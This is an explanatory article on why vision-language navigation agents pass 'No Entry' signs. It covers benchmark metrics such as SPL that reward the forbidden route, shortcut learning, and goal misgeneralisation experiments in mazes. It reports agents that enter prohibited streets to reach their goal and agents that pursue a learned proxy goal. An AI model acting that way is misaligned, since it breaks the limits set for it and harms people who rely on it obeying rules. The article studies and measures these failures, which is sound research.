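# Why vision-language navigation agents follow open paths past small signs, and how the failure is measured

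## How a navigation agent chooses its next step, and what goes wrong at a sign

In vision-and-language navigation (VLN), an agent follows a written route instruction using images from its camera. The agent may be a robot in a corridor or, far more often, a program moving through a simulator built from photographs of real buildings and streets. Since the first VLN benchmark for real buildings appeared in 2017, researchers have mostly studied whether the agent reaches its destination. More recently, some have studied whether it gets there by a permitted route.

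An agent driving through a city is told to "take the first left". At the junction, the street on the left is wide and empty and leads towards the goal, but a small "No Entry" sign stands at the corner. The agent turns into the street anyway. This example simplifies a run from *Rule-VLN* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which the instruction contained the words "the first left", a prohibitory sign stood in the way at the fourth step, and two street agents, Loc4plan and FLAME, went forward regardless. Wen and colleagues call this pattern the "Goal-driven trap", and their benchmark puts such signs on passable streets.

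### What the agent receives and returns

At each step the agent receives the instruction, a view of its surroundings and some record of the route so far. *LangNav* (2023) describes the usual indoor version, in which the view is a set of images, one for each direction around the agent. The agent chooses one of the images that lead somewhere and moves in that direction. To finish, it has to issue a STOP command. At the junction, the agent receives a four-word instruction, the surrounding images and a record of the streets behind it, and it chooses the image facing left. The sign is a patch of pixels in one of those images, and nothing else in the input shows that the street is off limits.

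Agents differ in how much of their surroundings they see and how much of the route they remember. Some receive the full panorama. Others receive a single frame with a restricted field of view, as does *FLAME* (2024), a street agent built on a large language model that also accepts images. A narrow frame can leave out a roadside sign, so Wen and colleagues widened FLAME's view from 60 to 120 degrees and retrained it to make the signs visible. For memory, the indoor agent in *Navigent* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) receives up to eight earlier images at each decision, sampled evenly along the route.

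Many of these tasks run on a navigation graph, a map of places (nodes) and permitted moves between them (edges). "Permitted" here means only physically possible. Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, built the graphs for the Room-to-Room (R2R) benchmark from 3D scans of 90 buildings. Each node is a spot where a panoramic camera had stood, on average 2.25 metres from the next. To decide which nodes to connect, they checked the straight lines between them for obstacles in the scan. They dropped connections longer than five metres and then checked every graph by hand for obstacles the scan had missed, such as windows and mirrors. The average graph has 117 nodes with about four exits each.

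An edge built this way means that a robot can get through, but the procedure doesn't check whether anyone is allowed to. The simulator offers the agent every neighbouring node within its field of view, so a corridor marked "Staff Only" appears among the available moves like any other corridor.

### Indoor routes, streets and objects

Room-to-Room contains 21,567 instructions with an average length of 29 words. A typical one sends the agent about ten metres through a building it has not seen before, out of an office, down a hallway and into the second room on the left. A later version, R2R-CE (short for "continuous environments"), drops the graph. The agent moves in small forward steps and turns in a simulator called Habitat, and it can bump into things. *Verify then Steer* (2026) describes a companion benchmark, RxR-CE, with longer routes and more detailed instructions in three languages.

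Street navigation followed a year after Room-to-Room, with *Touchdown* (Chen, Suhr and colleagues, 2018). *Touchdown* links 29,641 Google Street View panoramas of New York City into a graph with 61,319 edges. The agent can move forward, turn left, turn right or stop. Routes average 35 panoramas, compared with six in Room-to-Room, and the graph is so large that an agent is unlikely to find the goal by searching. The graph's edges have no direction, so an agent can travel either way along a one-way street in the simulator. Rule-VLN uses this graph, and the junction in the example belongs to this setting.

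In object-goal navigation (ObjectNav), the agent gets the name of a kind of object, such as "chair", and must find any instance of it in an unfamiliar building without a route to follow. Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, recommend counting an episode as a success only if the agent issues STOP at a reachable point within about a metre of the object, with the object in view or at least viewable from that point. As at the junction, the agent may head for an open doorway when it should go the other way, towards a partly visible object.

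Many of these agents now use pretrained models of two kinds. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text, which the surrounding software converts into moves. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Engineers also combine the two. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tests one such combination on robots, in which OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra reviews and refines the movements that a VLA proposes before the robot carries them out. In a combined system, information about a sign can be lost in either model or in the exchange between them.

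### What the standard scores count

Touchdown's main score is task completion (TC), the share of episodes in which the agent stops at the goal node or at one directly next to it. Indoor benchmarks call the equivalent figure the success rate and usually require a stop within three metres of the goal. Shortest-path distance (SPD) is the distance left between the stopping point and the goal, measured along the graph and averaged over episodes, so lower is better. Success weighted by path length (SPL), which Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed as the field's primary measure, discounts each success by the length of the detour:

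$$\text{SPL} = \operatorname{mean}\left[\, S \cdot \frac{\ell}{\max(\ell,\, p)} \,\right]$$

The mean is over all episodes. For each episode, $S$ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it did not, $\ell$ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and $p$ is the length of the agent's path.

Suppose the goal in the running example is 10 moves from the start through the forbidden street. The agent reaches the junction after four moves, and a legal detour from there makes the whole trip 16 moves. Of three agents that attempt the trip, one drives past the sign, one takes the detour, and one stops at the junction because it has found no legal route onward.

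| Agent | TC | SPL | SPD | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives past the sign | 1 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 0 | Yes |
| Takes the legal detour | 1 | 10/16 = 0.63 | 0 | No |
| Halts at the sign | 0 | 0 | 6 | No |

The agent that ignored the sign gets a perfect score. The agent that obeyed it by taking the detour loses more than a third of its SPL (success weighted by path length), and the agent that halted is scored as a failure. Batra and colleagues point out that SPL gives zero both to an agent that stops just short of the goal and to one that never leaves the start, so a cautious halt at a sign gets the same score as a breakdown.

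Recomputing the shortest path without the forbidden street at best gives the detour and the forbidden route the same score. The value of $\ell$ rises to 16, so the detour scores 1.00. But the forbidden route, with a length of 10, is now shorter than $\ell$, and because the formula caps the ratio at one, it also scores 1.00.

Scores that compare the agent's path with a reference path also penalise a legal detour when the reference runs through the forbidden street. Touchdown's third metric, success weighted by edit distance, counts how many panoramas in the agent's sequence would have to change to match the demonstration, and a legal detour adds many such changes. Normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW), a measure of how closely two paths agree that is common in indoor navigation, has the same bias.

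Anderson and colleagues explain in the Room-to-Room paper that they do not score the whole trajectory because many instructions do not specify the path. The 2018 recommendations include the number of infractions, such as contact with obstacles, only as an optional extra. The survey *From Instruction Following to Cognitive Navigation* (2026) lists seven standard metrics, all of which concern arrival, distance or fidelity to a path. Wen and colleagues had to add a separate count of violations for their benchmark.

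### How often agents now arrive

Indoor navigation agents now score very well on the standard measures. Navigent, published by Zhou and colleagues in November 2026, reaches a success rate of 84.0% and an SPL of 72.9% on the "val-unseen" split of R2R-CE, which has 1,839 episodes in buildings excluded from training. On RxR-CE, it reaches 86.0% and 69.1% over 3,669 episodes. OmniNav, the strongest earlier system in their comparison, reached a success rate of 69.5% on R2R-CE. When Room-to-Room appeared, its best learned agent succeeded in 20.4% of test episodes and people in 86.4%, though those tests used the easier graph version and different buildings. Navigent also completed 27 of 30 trials on a wheeled robot.

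Researchers now compare systems on val-unseen because the official test server closed in January 2026, as *PoseVLN* (2026) notes, and the test goals remain secret. A validation split offers weaker protection against tuning a system to the benchmark, though the difference in scores can be small. On the graph version, a much smaller agent in *Robust Vision-Language Navigation with Awareness of Instruction-Execution Progress* (2026) scored 77% on val-unseen and 74% on the hidden test set. General-purpose models are also close to the maximum score. The GPT-6 Astra study describes that model's success on the continuous benchmarks as approaching saturation. Its protocol lets the model study training routes beforehand and take up to ten times the usual number of steps, so its results are not directly comparable with Navigent's.

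Navigent's 84% figure covers reaching the destination but not obeying signs along the way. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-6, a general-purpose model, to make the agent's decisions, and left its weights unchanged. They added a set of geometric checks, called an execution critic, to detect whether a forward command produced forward motion, whether an obstacle is near, and whether the agent has overshot a doorway or landmark it had picked out. A separate review compares the route so far with the instruction. On 100 test episodes, the critic and the review together raised success from 77% to 82%. All of these checks help the agent reach its destination. If a "No Entry" sign hung beside an open doorway, the critic would register a clear path and good progress, and GPT-6 itself would have to rule out the doorway.

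### Geometric cues, semantic cues and shortcuts

At the junction, the agent sees two kinds of evidence. A geometric cue is visual evidence of where the agent can physically go, such as the width of the street, the empty asphalt or the gap between the buildings. A semantic cue is visual evidence that matters for what it means, such as a sign, a symbol or the identity of an object. Wen and colleagues reduce the difference to two questions, "can I go?" and "may I go?". A lowered barrier is both kinds of cue because it blocks the road and also forbids entry, so an agent that stops at barriers may be responding only to the obstruction. The "No Entry" sign is a better test of whether the agent responds to meaning because it leaves the road physically open.

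An agent can do well for years on geometric cues alone because they can act as a shortcut, a general problem in machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on the usual benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions, such as those of the real world. Only some of the rules a network could implement fit the training data, and only some of those also work on new test data from the same source. The remaining rules include shortcuts, which fail when the data change in a systematic way, and the intended rule, which keeps working.

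"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives the example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns the positions and ignores the shapes. It scores well on new images with the same arrangement but does no better than chance when the positions change. Image classifiers similarly recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach.

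The driving agent may have learned either "enter the first open street on the left" or "enter the first open street on the left unless something forbids it". If every open street in the training and test data is also permitted, the two rules produce the same actions and scores. They lead to different actions only when a street is open but forbidden. It is an inference that the agent at the junction has learned the simpler rule, but its high score elsewhere is not evidence against this.

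The agent arguably did exactly what it was told, since it was instructed to take the first left and signs weren't mentioned. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended rule depends on who is judging, so designers of a navigation benchmark have to specify the rule before they can count violations. This is easy for traffic signs, since a human driver with the same directions would still have to obey them. The rule is less obvious for an office door marked "Private", because the person giving the instruction may have the authority to send the robot in.

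### Three explanations of the same wrong turn

Three explanations fit the agent's path through the junction: it did not detect the sign, it detected the sign but did not interpret it correctly, or it interpreted the sign correctly but did not act on it. Each needs a different fix. For example, a sharper camera would not help an agent that had already recognized that the street was forbidden.

"Not seen" covers every case in which usable information from the sign does not reach the agent's decision. The sign may lie outside the frame, or it may shrink to a few pixels when the software resizes the image. Researchers can test for this by enlarging the sign, or by giving the agent a close-up, while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. If the agent then stops, it already had the knowledge it needed and had failed only because it did not see the sign.

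An agent that has not understood the sign can report a red disc with a white bar and still fail to connect it with the street on the left. It might not recognize the symbol, or it might assign the sign to the wrong road. Enlarging the sign will not help, but stating the consequence in words ("vehicles may not enter the street on the left") should.

In the remaining possibility, which is the most troubling for safety, the agent correctly answers that the street is forbidden when asked about the image, then drives in anyway. Neither a close-up nor a spoken rule changes the action, because the instruction, the open road or habits learned in training outweigh a fact the model can already state.

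A researcher can run these tests in order, showing the agent the original scene, then adding a close-up of the sign, then the sign's name in text, then what the sign forbids, and noting the step at which the agent first stops. An agent that never stops has a problem besides seeing the sign and understanding it.

The ladder has two weak points. First, asking a model about a sign directs it to the sign, so a correct answer to "is there a No Entry sign here?" does not prove that the sign influenced its earlier, unprompted decision. A fair comparison must use the same image at the same resolution for both the question and the action. Second, an agent may stop at a sign without understanding it. Geirhos and colleagues advise against assuming a high-level ability where a shortcut would explain the result. An agent that halts at every red disc would pass the "No Entry" test, but it would also halt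 at a round red shop sign. Testing it with a harmless sign of the same size and colour, in the same place, would reveal the shortcut.

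## Why training rewards reading the layout

Many navigation agents learn by imitation. Researchers collect routes that lead to the goal and train a network to reproduce the moves. This training pushes an agent towards noticing "No Entry" signs only if obeying a sign changed some of the moves in those routes.

### Learning from shortest paths

For each Room-to-Room demonstration, software finds the shortest path between two points on the navigation graph, and a person who has moved along that path in the simulator writes an instruction for it. Training then follows the path one node at a time. At each node, the network returns a probability for every available move, including STOP. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the demonstrated move. It is 0 when that probability is 1, 0.69 when it is one half, and 4.6 when it is 1%. The training algorithm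 calculates how each weight in the network contributed to the loss, adjusts the weights slightly to lower it, and moves on to the next example.

*Shifting the Baseline* (Thomason, Gordon and Bisk, 2018) describes two ways to train a navigation agent. Under teacher forcing, the agent always takes the demonstrated move, whatever it predicted, so it sees only places along the correct route. Under student forcing, the agent takes a move sampled from its own predictions, and at each location it is trained to predict the next move on the shortest path to the goal. Student forcing shows the agent more of the building and gives it practice at recovering from mistakes.

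Posted prohibitions don't affect the moves the agent learns to copy in either variant. The graph's edges don't reflect them, so a shortest path can run through a door marked "Staff Only". Under student forcing, an agent that turned away from the door would receive a target pointing back to it as long as the route through it remained shorter. A sign can still help as a landmark, for example when the instruction ends with "stop at the exit sign".

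### How much a sign can lower the loss

Information theory puts a limit on what an agent can gain from the sign. Let $a$ be the demonstrated move and $c$ the cue, here what the sign forbids. Let $g$ be the layout, together with the instruction and the route so far. If $p$ is the true frequency of each move in the demonstrations, a network $q$ that uses only $g$ has an average loss of

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln q(a \mid g)] = H(a \mid g) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\cdot \mid g)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid g))\big]$$

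The first term, the conditional entropy, measures how unpredictable the move remains once $g$ is known. The second measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true frequencies. It is never negative, so even a perfectly trained network cannot get below $H(a \mid g)$. For a network that also uses the cue, the floor drops to $H(a \mid g, c)$. The most the cue can lower the loss is therefore the gap between the two floors, which is called the conditional mutual information:

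$$I(a; c \mid g) = H(a \mid g) - H(a \mid g, c)$$

Suppose that layout and instruction together always point to one obvious move, and that signs overturn it in 1% of steps. A predictor that ignores signs is right 99% of the time. Its best strategy is to give the obvious move a probability of 0.99, for an average loss of

$$-0.99 \ln 0.99 - 0.01 \ln 0.01 \approx 0.056$$

The unit is the nat, the measure of information that goes with natural logarithms. A predictor that also reads the signs perfectly has a loss of zero, so learning everything about signs gains 0.056 nats per step. By comparison, a network that knew nothing and spread its probability evenly over four exits would lose 1.39 nats. Learning the layout and the instruction removes 1.33 of them. The gain from signs depends on how often they change the demonstrated move:

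| Steps in which a sign overturns the obvious move | Accuracy without signs | Most that signs can lower the loss (nats per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.056 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.008 |
| Never | 100% | 0 |

The last row covers both demonstrations that contain no signs and demonstrations that run straight past them, but these affect an agent that already hesitates at signs differently. When the data contains no signs, the hesitation adds nothing to the loss, so training doesn't directly discourage it. When the demonstrations run past signs, an agent that gives the forbidden street a probability of only 10% incurs a loss of 2.3 nats each time, and training pushes it to stop hesitating.

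Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, derive this bound for robot arms, with the written instruction as the cue and the camera image as what is already known. The algebra is the same for signs and layouts. They also use a second limit, $I(a; c \mid g) \le H(c \mid g)$, so a cue can add little if the rest of the input already predicts it. In their example, seeing a drawer makes it very likely that the instruction is to open or close it. In a street, a sign that appeared only beside closed barriers would be redundant in the same way. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) gives an earlier version of Xu and colleagues' argument, and *LangForce* (2026) calls the result a "vision shortcut".

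The bound shows how much a network can gain from a cue, but the network may learn the cue even when the gain is small. Xu and colleagues also assume that gradient descent from random weights favours the simpler of two almost equally good solutions, and so conclude that training will produce a policy that ignores the cue. This assumption is plausible but doesn't follow from the algebra. Some individual losses are also large even though the average is small. In the 1% example, the predictor that ignores signs loses 0.01 nats at an ordinary step and 4.6 nats at each step where a sign matters, so those few steps produce strong corrections. Whether the network learns a general rule about signs from these corrections depends on how many different examples the data contain and how easily the network can pick out the sign.

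A small loss per step can also mean frequent violations per route. If signs mattered independently in 1% of steps, about 30% of 35-step routes would contain at least one such step. An agent that acts correctly on 99% of steps could therefore break a rule on that many routes.

### Early agents that did as well without vision

In the first two years of Room-to-Room, researchers found that agents were neglecting some of their input. Thomason and colleagues replaced one input at a time with zeros, retrained the original agent and compared success rates. Every version still received its previous action and a signal showing which actions were available, such as whether it could move forward. Their simple baseline picked a random direction and walked up to five steps.

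| Agent's inputs | Teacher forcing, unseen buildings | Student forcing, unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Images and instruction | 19.6% | 21.8% |
| Instruction only | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Images only | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| Neither | 17.1% | 3.2% |
| Simple baseline | 16.3% | 16.3% |

Under teacher forcing, the agent did better in unfamiliar buildings without images than with them. Even the agent that received neither images nor instructions beat the simple baseline, because it had learned regularities such as how far forward a typical route goes and that a left turn rarely follows a right turn. Under student forcing, the agent with both images and instructions clearly did best. Thomason and colleagues tentatively attribute this to more exploration and more training. The agent's failure to use images therefore depended on the training method as well as the data. Thomason and colleagues recommended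 that every new paper report results with vision removed and with language removed, because many had removed only one.

The original agent was weak, so stronger designs might have used their images better. *Are You Looking?* (Hu, Fried and colleagues, 2019) tested two of the best systems of the time, Speaker-Follower and Self-Monitoring, with the visual features set to zero during both training and testing. The agents still received the route structure, meaning the directions they could move in from each point.

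| System and training | Familiar buildings: with vision / without | Unseen buildings: with vision / without |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower, student forcing | 53.3% / 29.7% | 29.0% / 31.7% |
| Speaker-Follower, teacher forcing | 40.4% / 34.1% | 29.0% / 35.2% |
| Self-Monitoring, student forcing | 62.8% / 36.1% | 40.5% / 39.7% |
| Self-Monitoring, teacher forcing | 44.0% / 34.3% | 32.8% / 32.2% |

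Vision helped a lot in the buildings used for training. In new buildings, it lowered Speaker-Follower's success and made almost no difference to Self-Monitoring's. Hu and colleagues suggest that with only 61 training buildings, an agent may learn what one staircase looks like and fail to recognise a different one. Route structure carries over to new buildings more easily. If the instruction is "turn left at the couch" and there is only one place to turn left, the agent can follow it without seeing a couch.

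The simulator supplied the layout in these experiments, so the blind agents never had to work out from pixels where a corridor was. The results therefore show that route structure was enough for many instructions, but not that an agent can find its way through open space without a camera.

The images did contain useful information. When Hu and colleagues averaged the predictions of a seeing and a blind Self-Monitoring agent, success in unseen buildings rose to 46.9%, compared with 43.5% for two seeing agents and 41.0% for two blind ones. The seeing and the blind agent evidently failed on different instructions. A combined system that also received a list of detected objects and their attributes reached 51.9%, while a single network with the same images and object list reached only 39.5%. Better visual information alone was not enough to make an agent use it. Using a separate predictor for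 each kind of input kept the system from relying on route structure and neglecting the other inputs.

### Removing the habits from the routes

Shortest paths also tend to run through the same central corridors, so at many nodes one exit appears in the data far more often than the others. In *Take the Scenic Route* (2020), Yu, Deng and colleagues called these regularities "action priors" and measured how far an agent could get on them alone. They counted how often each edge appeared in a large set of machine-annotated shortest paths, then built an agent that took the most common exit five times in a row, without an instruction or any images. In familiar buildings, it reached the goal in 35% of episodes, compared with 12% for an agent that took random exits and 66% for the full Speaker-Follower agent. Knowing its location and the most common exit there was enough for over half of the full agent's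 success rate. These counts are specific to each building, though, so they don't help in a new one.

To fix this, they trained the agent on random walks. Each walk started at a random point, had a length drawn from the usual distribution and never visited a node twice. They discarded routes that ended less than three metres from the start. A second network, trained to describe routes, wrote an instruction for each remaining walk. At 96% of nodes in the resulting data, the routes took each exit almost equally often. The agent trained for 40,000 iterations on these routes and then for 20,000 on the original data.

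Success in unseen buildings was 38.9%, compared with 33.8% for an agent trained on extra shortest paths instead. SPL (success weighted by path length) was 36.0%, compared with 31.0%. In familiar buildings, success was slightly lower, at 53.0% compared with 54.0%. Both agents used teacher forcing, so the type of extra route was the main difference between them. Student forcing with extra shortest paths gave the highest success rate in familiar buildings, 61.6%, but only 29.7% in unseen ones.

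The random walks raised $H(a \mid g)$ for an agent that knew only the building. The next move became harder to guess from the location, so the instruction could add more information. But random walks would not teach an agent to obey signs. A random walk can pass a "No Entry" sign just as a shortest path can, so the demonstrated moves would still be independent of what the signs forbid. Training data can teach obedience to signs only if some of the routes turn away from them.

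### What has changed since

Current agents rely on their cameras more than agents did in 2019. *Think Hierarchically, Act Dynamically* (2025) tests an agent on REVERIE, an indoor navigation benchmark that also requires the agent to identify a particular object. Removing vision lowered success in unseen buildings by 9.17 percentage points, and removing the instruction lowered it by 14.36. REVERIE differs from Room-to-Room, so these numbers are not directly comparable with those of Hu and colleagues, but vision now clearly helps in new buildings.

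*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (Makowski, Gode and colleagues, 2026) studied four agents built on vision-language models (VLMs): CorrectNav, DualVLN, AwareVLN and NaVILA. The researchers blurred parts of the images or changed words in the instruction and measured how much each agent's planned movement changed. All four agents responded to current images, remembered images and instructions, but for NaVILA the words mattered mostly at the start of a route. The researchers suggest that the instruction sets NaVILA's initial direction and that what the agent sees drives most of its later moves.

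An agent can depend on its images but use the wrong parts of them. Makowski and colleagues marked by hand the regions that mattered for the next move at 200 decision points, then measured what share of the pixels that most influenced the agent fell inside those regions. For the top 1% of pixels, the share ranged from 48% for NaVILA to 66% for CorrectNav. For the top 10%, it ranged from 42% to 55%. They conclude that the agents are about as sensitive to regions a person would call irrelevant as to relevant ones, and they name shortcuts and limited training data as possible reasons. A share of about half can still be better than chance, since a random set of pixels would score 33% if the marked regions covered a third of the image.

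Fine-tuning also leaves much of the original VLM in place. DualVLN, which is built on Qwen2.5-VL, gives its directions as arrow symbols, but Makowski and colleagues found that it still contained the base model's internal features for words such as "left" and "forward". When they fixed the neurons associated with "left" and "right" at values favouring "left", left turns increased by 7.8% and right turns fell by 3.0%. The test covered only five episodes and concerned directions, not prohibitions, but it suggests that a concept from pretraining can survive navigation training and still affect the agent's movements.

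The argument about the loss applies to agents that learn from demonstrations, including these four. It does not apply to Navigent, the indoor agent that uses GPT-6 with unchanged weights, because GPT-6 was never trained with a navigation loss. If Navigent went past a sign, the cause would have to be something else, such as the images it received, its prompt or GPT-6's earlier training.

### The cheese in the corner

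Photographs of real buildings contain too many correlated features to show exactly which one an agent has learned, but researchers can control the correlation in simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a network to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese. The network learned by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. It tried moves, received a reward for reaching the cheese, and became more likely to repeat the moves that had led there.

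Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse agent to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese in the top right corner. When they later put it elsewhere, the mouse still found its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. The reward was correct, since the mouse received it only for reaching the cheese. But because the cheese was always in the same place during training, the walls and the mouse's position already determined the best move, and seeing the cheese added no information about it ($I(a; c \mid g) = 0$ in the notation used above).

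Langosco and colleagues then varied the strength of the correlation by placing the cheese at random within a square region in the top right, which ranged from one to 16 cells wide. The wider the region, the more often the mouse found cheese placed anywhere in the maze. But it continued to favour the corner until the region was quite large, so it kept using the shortcut even when the correlation was imperfect.

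In a second game, CoinRun, the agent runs from left to right past obstacles to a coin that always lies at the far end. With the coin in a random place, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. Here a small change to the training data made a large difference. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed it much less often, and higher percentages helped further. (Minimax-regret training takes this idea further by searching for levels on which the agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve.)

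The CoinRun result is evidence against a pessimistic reading of the 0.056 nats. An agent can still learn a cue that matters in a small share of cases if it meets enough of them. With 100,000 training levels, the usual number in these experiments, 2% is about 2,000 levels. A coin is also much easier to learn about than a sign, because it is one fixed image that always means the same thing, while traffic signs vary in appearance and may apply to only one of several streets.

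### Inside a maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of these networks, which has 3.5 million parameters and had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5 by 5 region. They ran it in about 5,200 mazes with the cheese outside that region, each with a "decision square" where the path to the cheese and the path to the top right corner separate.

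The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so the network had not simply learned to go to the corner. A statistical model predicted the mouse's choice from three distances with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered most, and accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was near the corner, where it had been during training. The other two distances were the number of steps and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The straight-line distance helped to predict the choice even after accounting for the number of steps, although it doesn't affect how long the trip takes. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the pursuit.

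Networks trained with the cheese in a 1 by 1 or 2 by 2 region did not pursue it outside the top right area. With slightly more variation in training, a network sometimes pursued the cheese and sometimes went to the top right out of habit.

Mini and colleagues next looked for the parts of the network that track the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 channels, the high values appeared where the cheese was. To check that these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced the channels' values with those from other mazes. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

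They could also steer the mouse by hand. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers at that depth, in a single channel, often sent the mouse towards the corresponding part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. With any of the edits, it was still hard to steer the mouse to targets far from the route to the top right corner.

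For a second set of edits, they recorded the network's activity with and without the cheese and took the difference. Subtracting this "cheese vector" made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, often as though the cheese were invisible, but adding it had no effect. They built a similar vector for the corner. Adding it drew the mouse to the corner more strongly, but subtracting it did not weaken the attraction. A repair would need to strengthen the pull of the cheese and weaken the pull of the corner, and these edits did neither.

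Of the three explanations for passing a sign, "did not act on it" fits this network better than "did not see it". Its channels tracked the cheese across different locations, and their values influenced its moves, yet in many mazes the mouse still went to the corner. The network is too small for it to be useful to ask whether it "understood" the cheese. The experiment shows that an agent may not follow a cue even when the cue is represented inside it.

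### Goals learned first

Navigation agents usually go through general pretraining and then one or more rounds of training on routes. The order could matter if engineers add examples with signs at the end. Brown and Young (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) studied such training sequences in small mazes. Their networks, with 4.8 million parameters, learned to reach an object with a certain shape and colour, such as a red cross, and some then trained on a second object. For every pair of 24 possible objects, Brown and Young placed both in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first in each of 100 episodes.

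Although most of the objects were new to the agents, a single score per object predicted with about 90% accuracy which of two objects an agent would reach more often. Shape influenced the choices more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that were no longer rewarded. When the first and second goals shared a feature, the agent came to rely on that feature more and learned less about the second goal's new features. For example, if the first goal was a red cross and the second a red ring, the agent would learn less about the ring shape than it would after an unrelated first goal.

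Brown and Young connect this to "gradient starvation", in which easily learned features dominate the corrections during training and suppress the learning of others. The same could happen to an agent that has learned from thousands of routes to enter open streets and then trains on a few with signs, because the open street would already predict most of the correct moves. This is an extrapolation, and the order of the training stages had a modest overall effect in Brown and Young's data. A model that ignored the order predicted the agents' preferences almost as well as one that included it.

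### What small networks leave open

The maze experiments show clearly that a correct reward and a visible cue do not guarantee that an agent learns to follow the cue, because the researchers controlled the correlation and could break it. The experiments are less reliable for predicting which feature an agent will prefer. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently because colour influenced its choice more than shape did. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape had more influence than colour.

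Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to investigate the preference for yellow. They found that shrinking the game image before passing it to the network had made line objects invisible about half of the time, and gems only about 20% of the time. After they corrected this, their first agent still preferred the gem. The main cause was that digital images store yellow as a mixture of red and green, and each agent had learned to detect the line mostly through one of these channels. Many agents chose the line when it was green instead of red. The agents differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and their training levels. Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, although their large number of similar agents partly makes up for this.

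The maze networks began with random weights and could learn about cheese only from the game, whereas a pretrained VLM may know what a "No Entry" sign means before it sees its first navigation route. It should then need fewer examples to link the sign to a move, perhaps fewer than the 2% in CoinRun suggests. But this knowledge does not prevent the agent from learning to pass signs when the demonstrations do so, because the loss penalises hesitation even when a sign causes it.

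Some evidence suggests that pretrained robot models also fail to use information they have. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tested five models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. A simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the models' late layers with over 99% accuracy, but the models used the instruction only when the scene left the goal unclear. A street agent with the same tendency would be most likely to ignore a sign where the open road and the route instruction indicate the same next move, as they do at the junction with the "No Entry" sign.

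## How a small sign is lost between the camera and the decision

A pretrained model can use what it learned about "No Entry" signs only if enough of the sign reaches it. The camera has to capture the sign, the software has to keep enough of its pixels, and the image encoder has to turn those pixels into usable features. If the sign matters later in the route, the agent's memory has to hold it too. If the sign is lost at any of these stages, the street looks open to the agent.

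### Field of view

A camera's horizontal field of view is the angle between the left and right edges of its image. With an ordinary, distortion-free lens, an object of width $w$ at a distance $d$ ahead spans

$$n = \frac{w}{d} \cdot \frac{N}{2\tan(\theta/2)}$$

pixels, where $N$ is the width of the image in pixels and $\theta$ is the field of view. Take a sign 0.6 m wide, 20 m ahead, in an image 448 pixels wide. With a 60-degree view, the sign spans about 12 pixels. With a 120-degree view, it spans about 4. Doubling the angle cuts the sign's width to a third because the formula uses the tangent of half the angle. Image encoders typically divide the image into square patches 14 pixels wide, so the sign doesn't fill a single patch in either view. These numbers are illustrative and are not the settings of any particular model.

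A wider view keeps more signs in the frame but makes each one smaller. The table also includes a second case, a sign 3 m to the side of the agent's line of travel.

| | 60-degree view | 120-degree view |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the sign at 20 m | 12 pixels (0.83 patches) | 4 pixels (0.28 patches) |
| Distance at which the sign is one patch wide | 16.6 m | 5.5 m |
| Distance at which a sign 3 m to the side leaves the frame | 5.2 m | 1.7 m |

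In the narrow view, the roadside sign is in the frame and at least one patch wide for about 11 m of the approach. In the wide view, this stretch is less than 4 m long, and a street agent that jumps from one panorama to the next may not stop within it. But the wide view shows signs that the narrow one misses, such as a sign 45 degrees to the left at a junction. Wen and colleagues made this tradeoff when they widened FLAME's view. The image would have to be three times as wide to keep the sign at 12 pixels in the 120-degree view, and it would have about nine times as many patches if its height grew in proportion.

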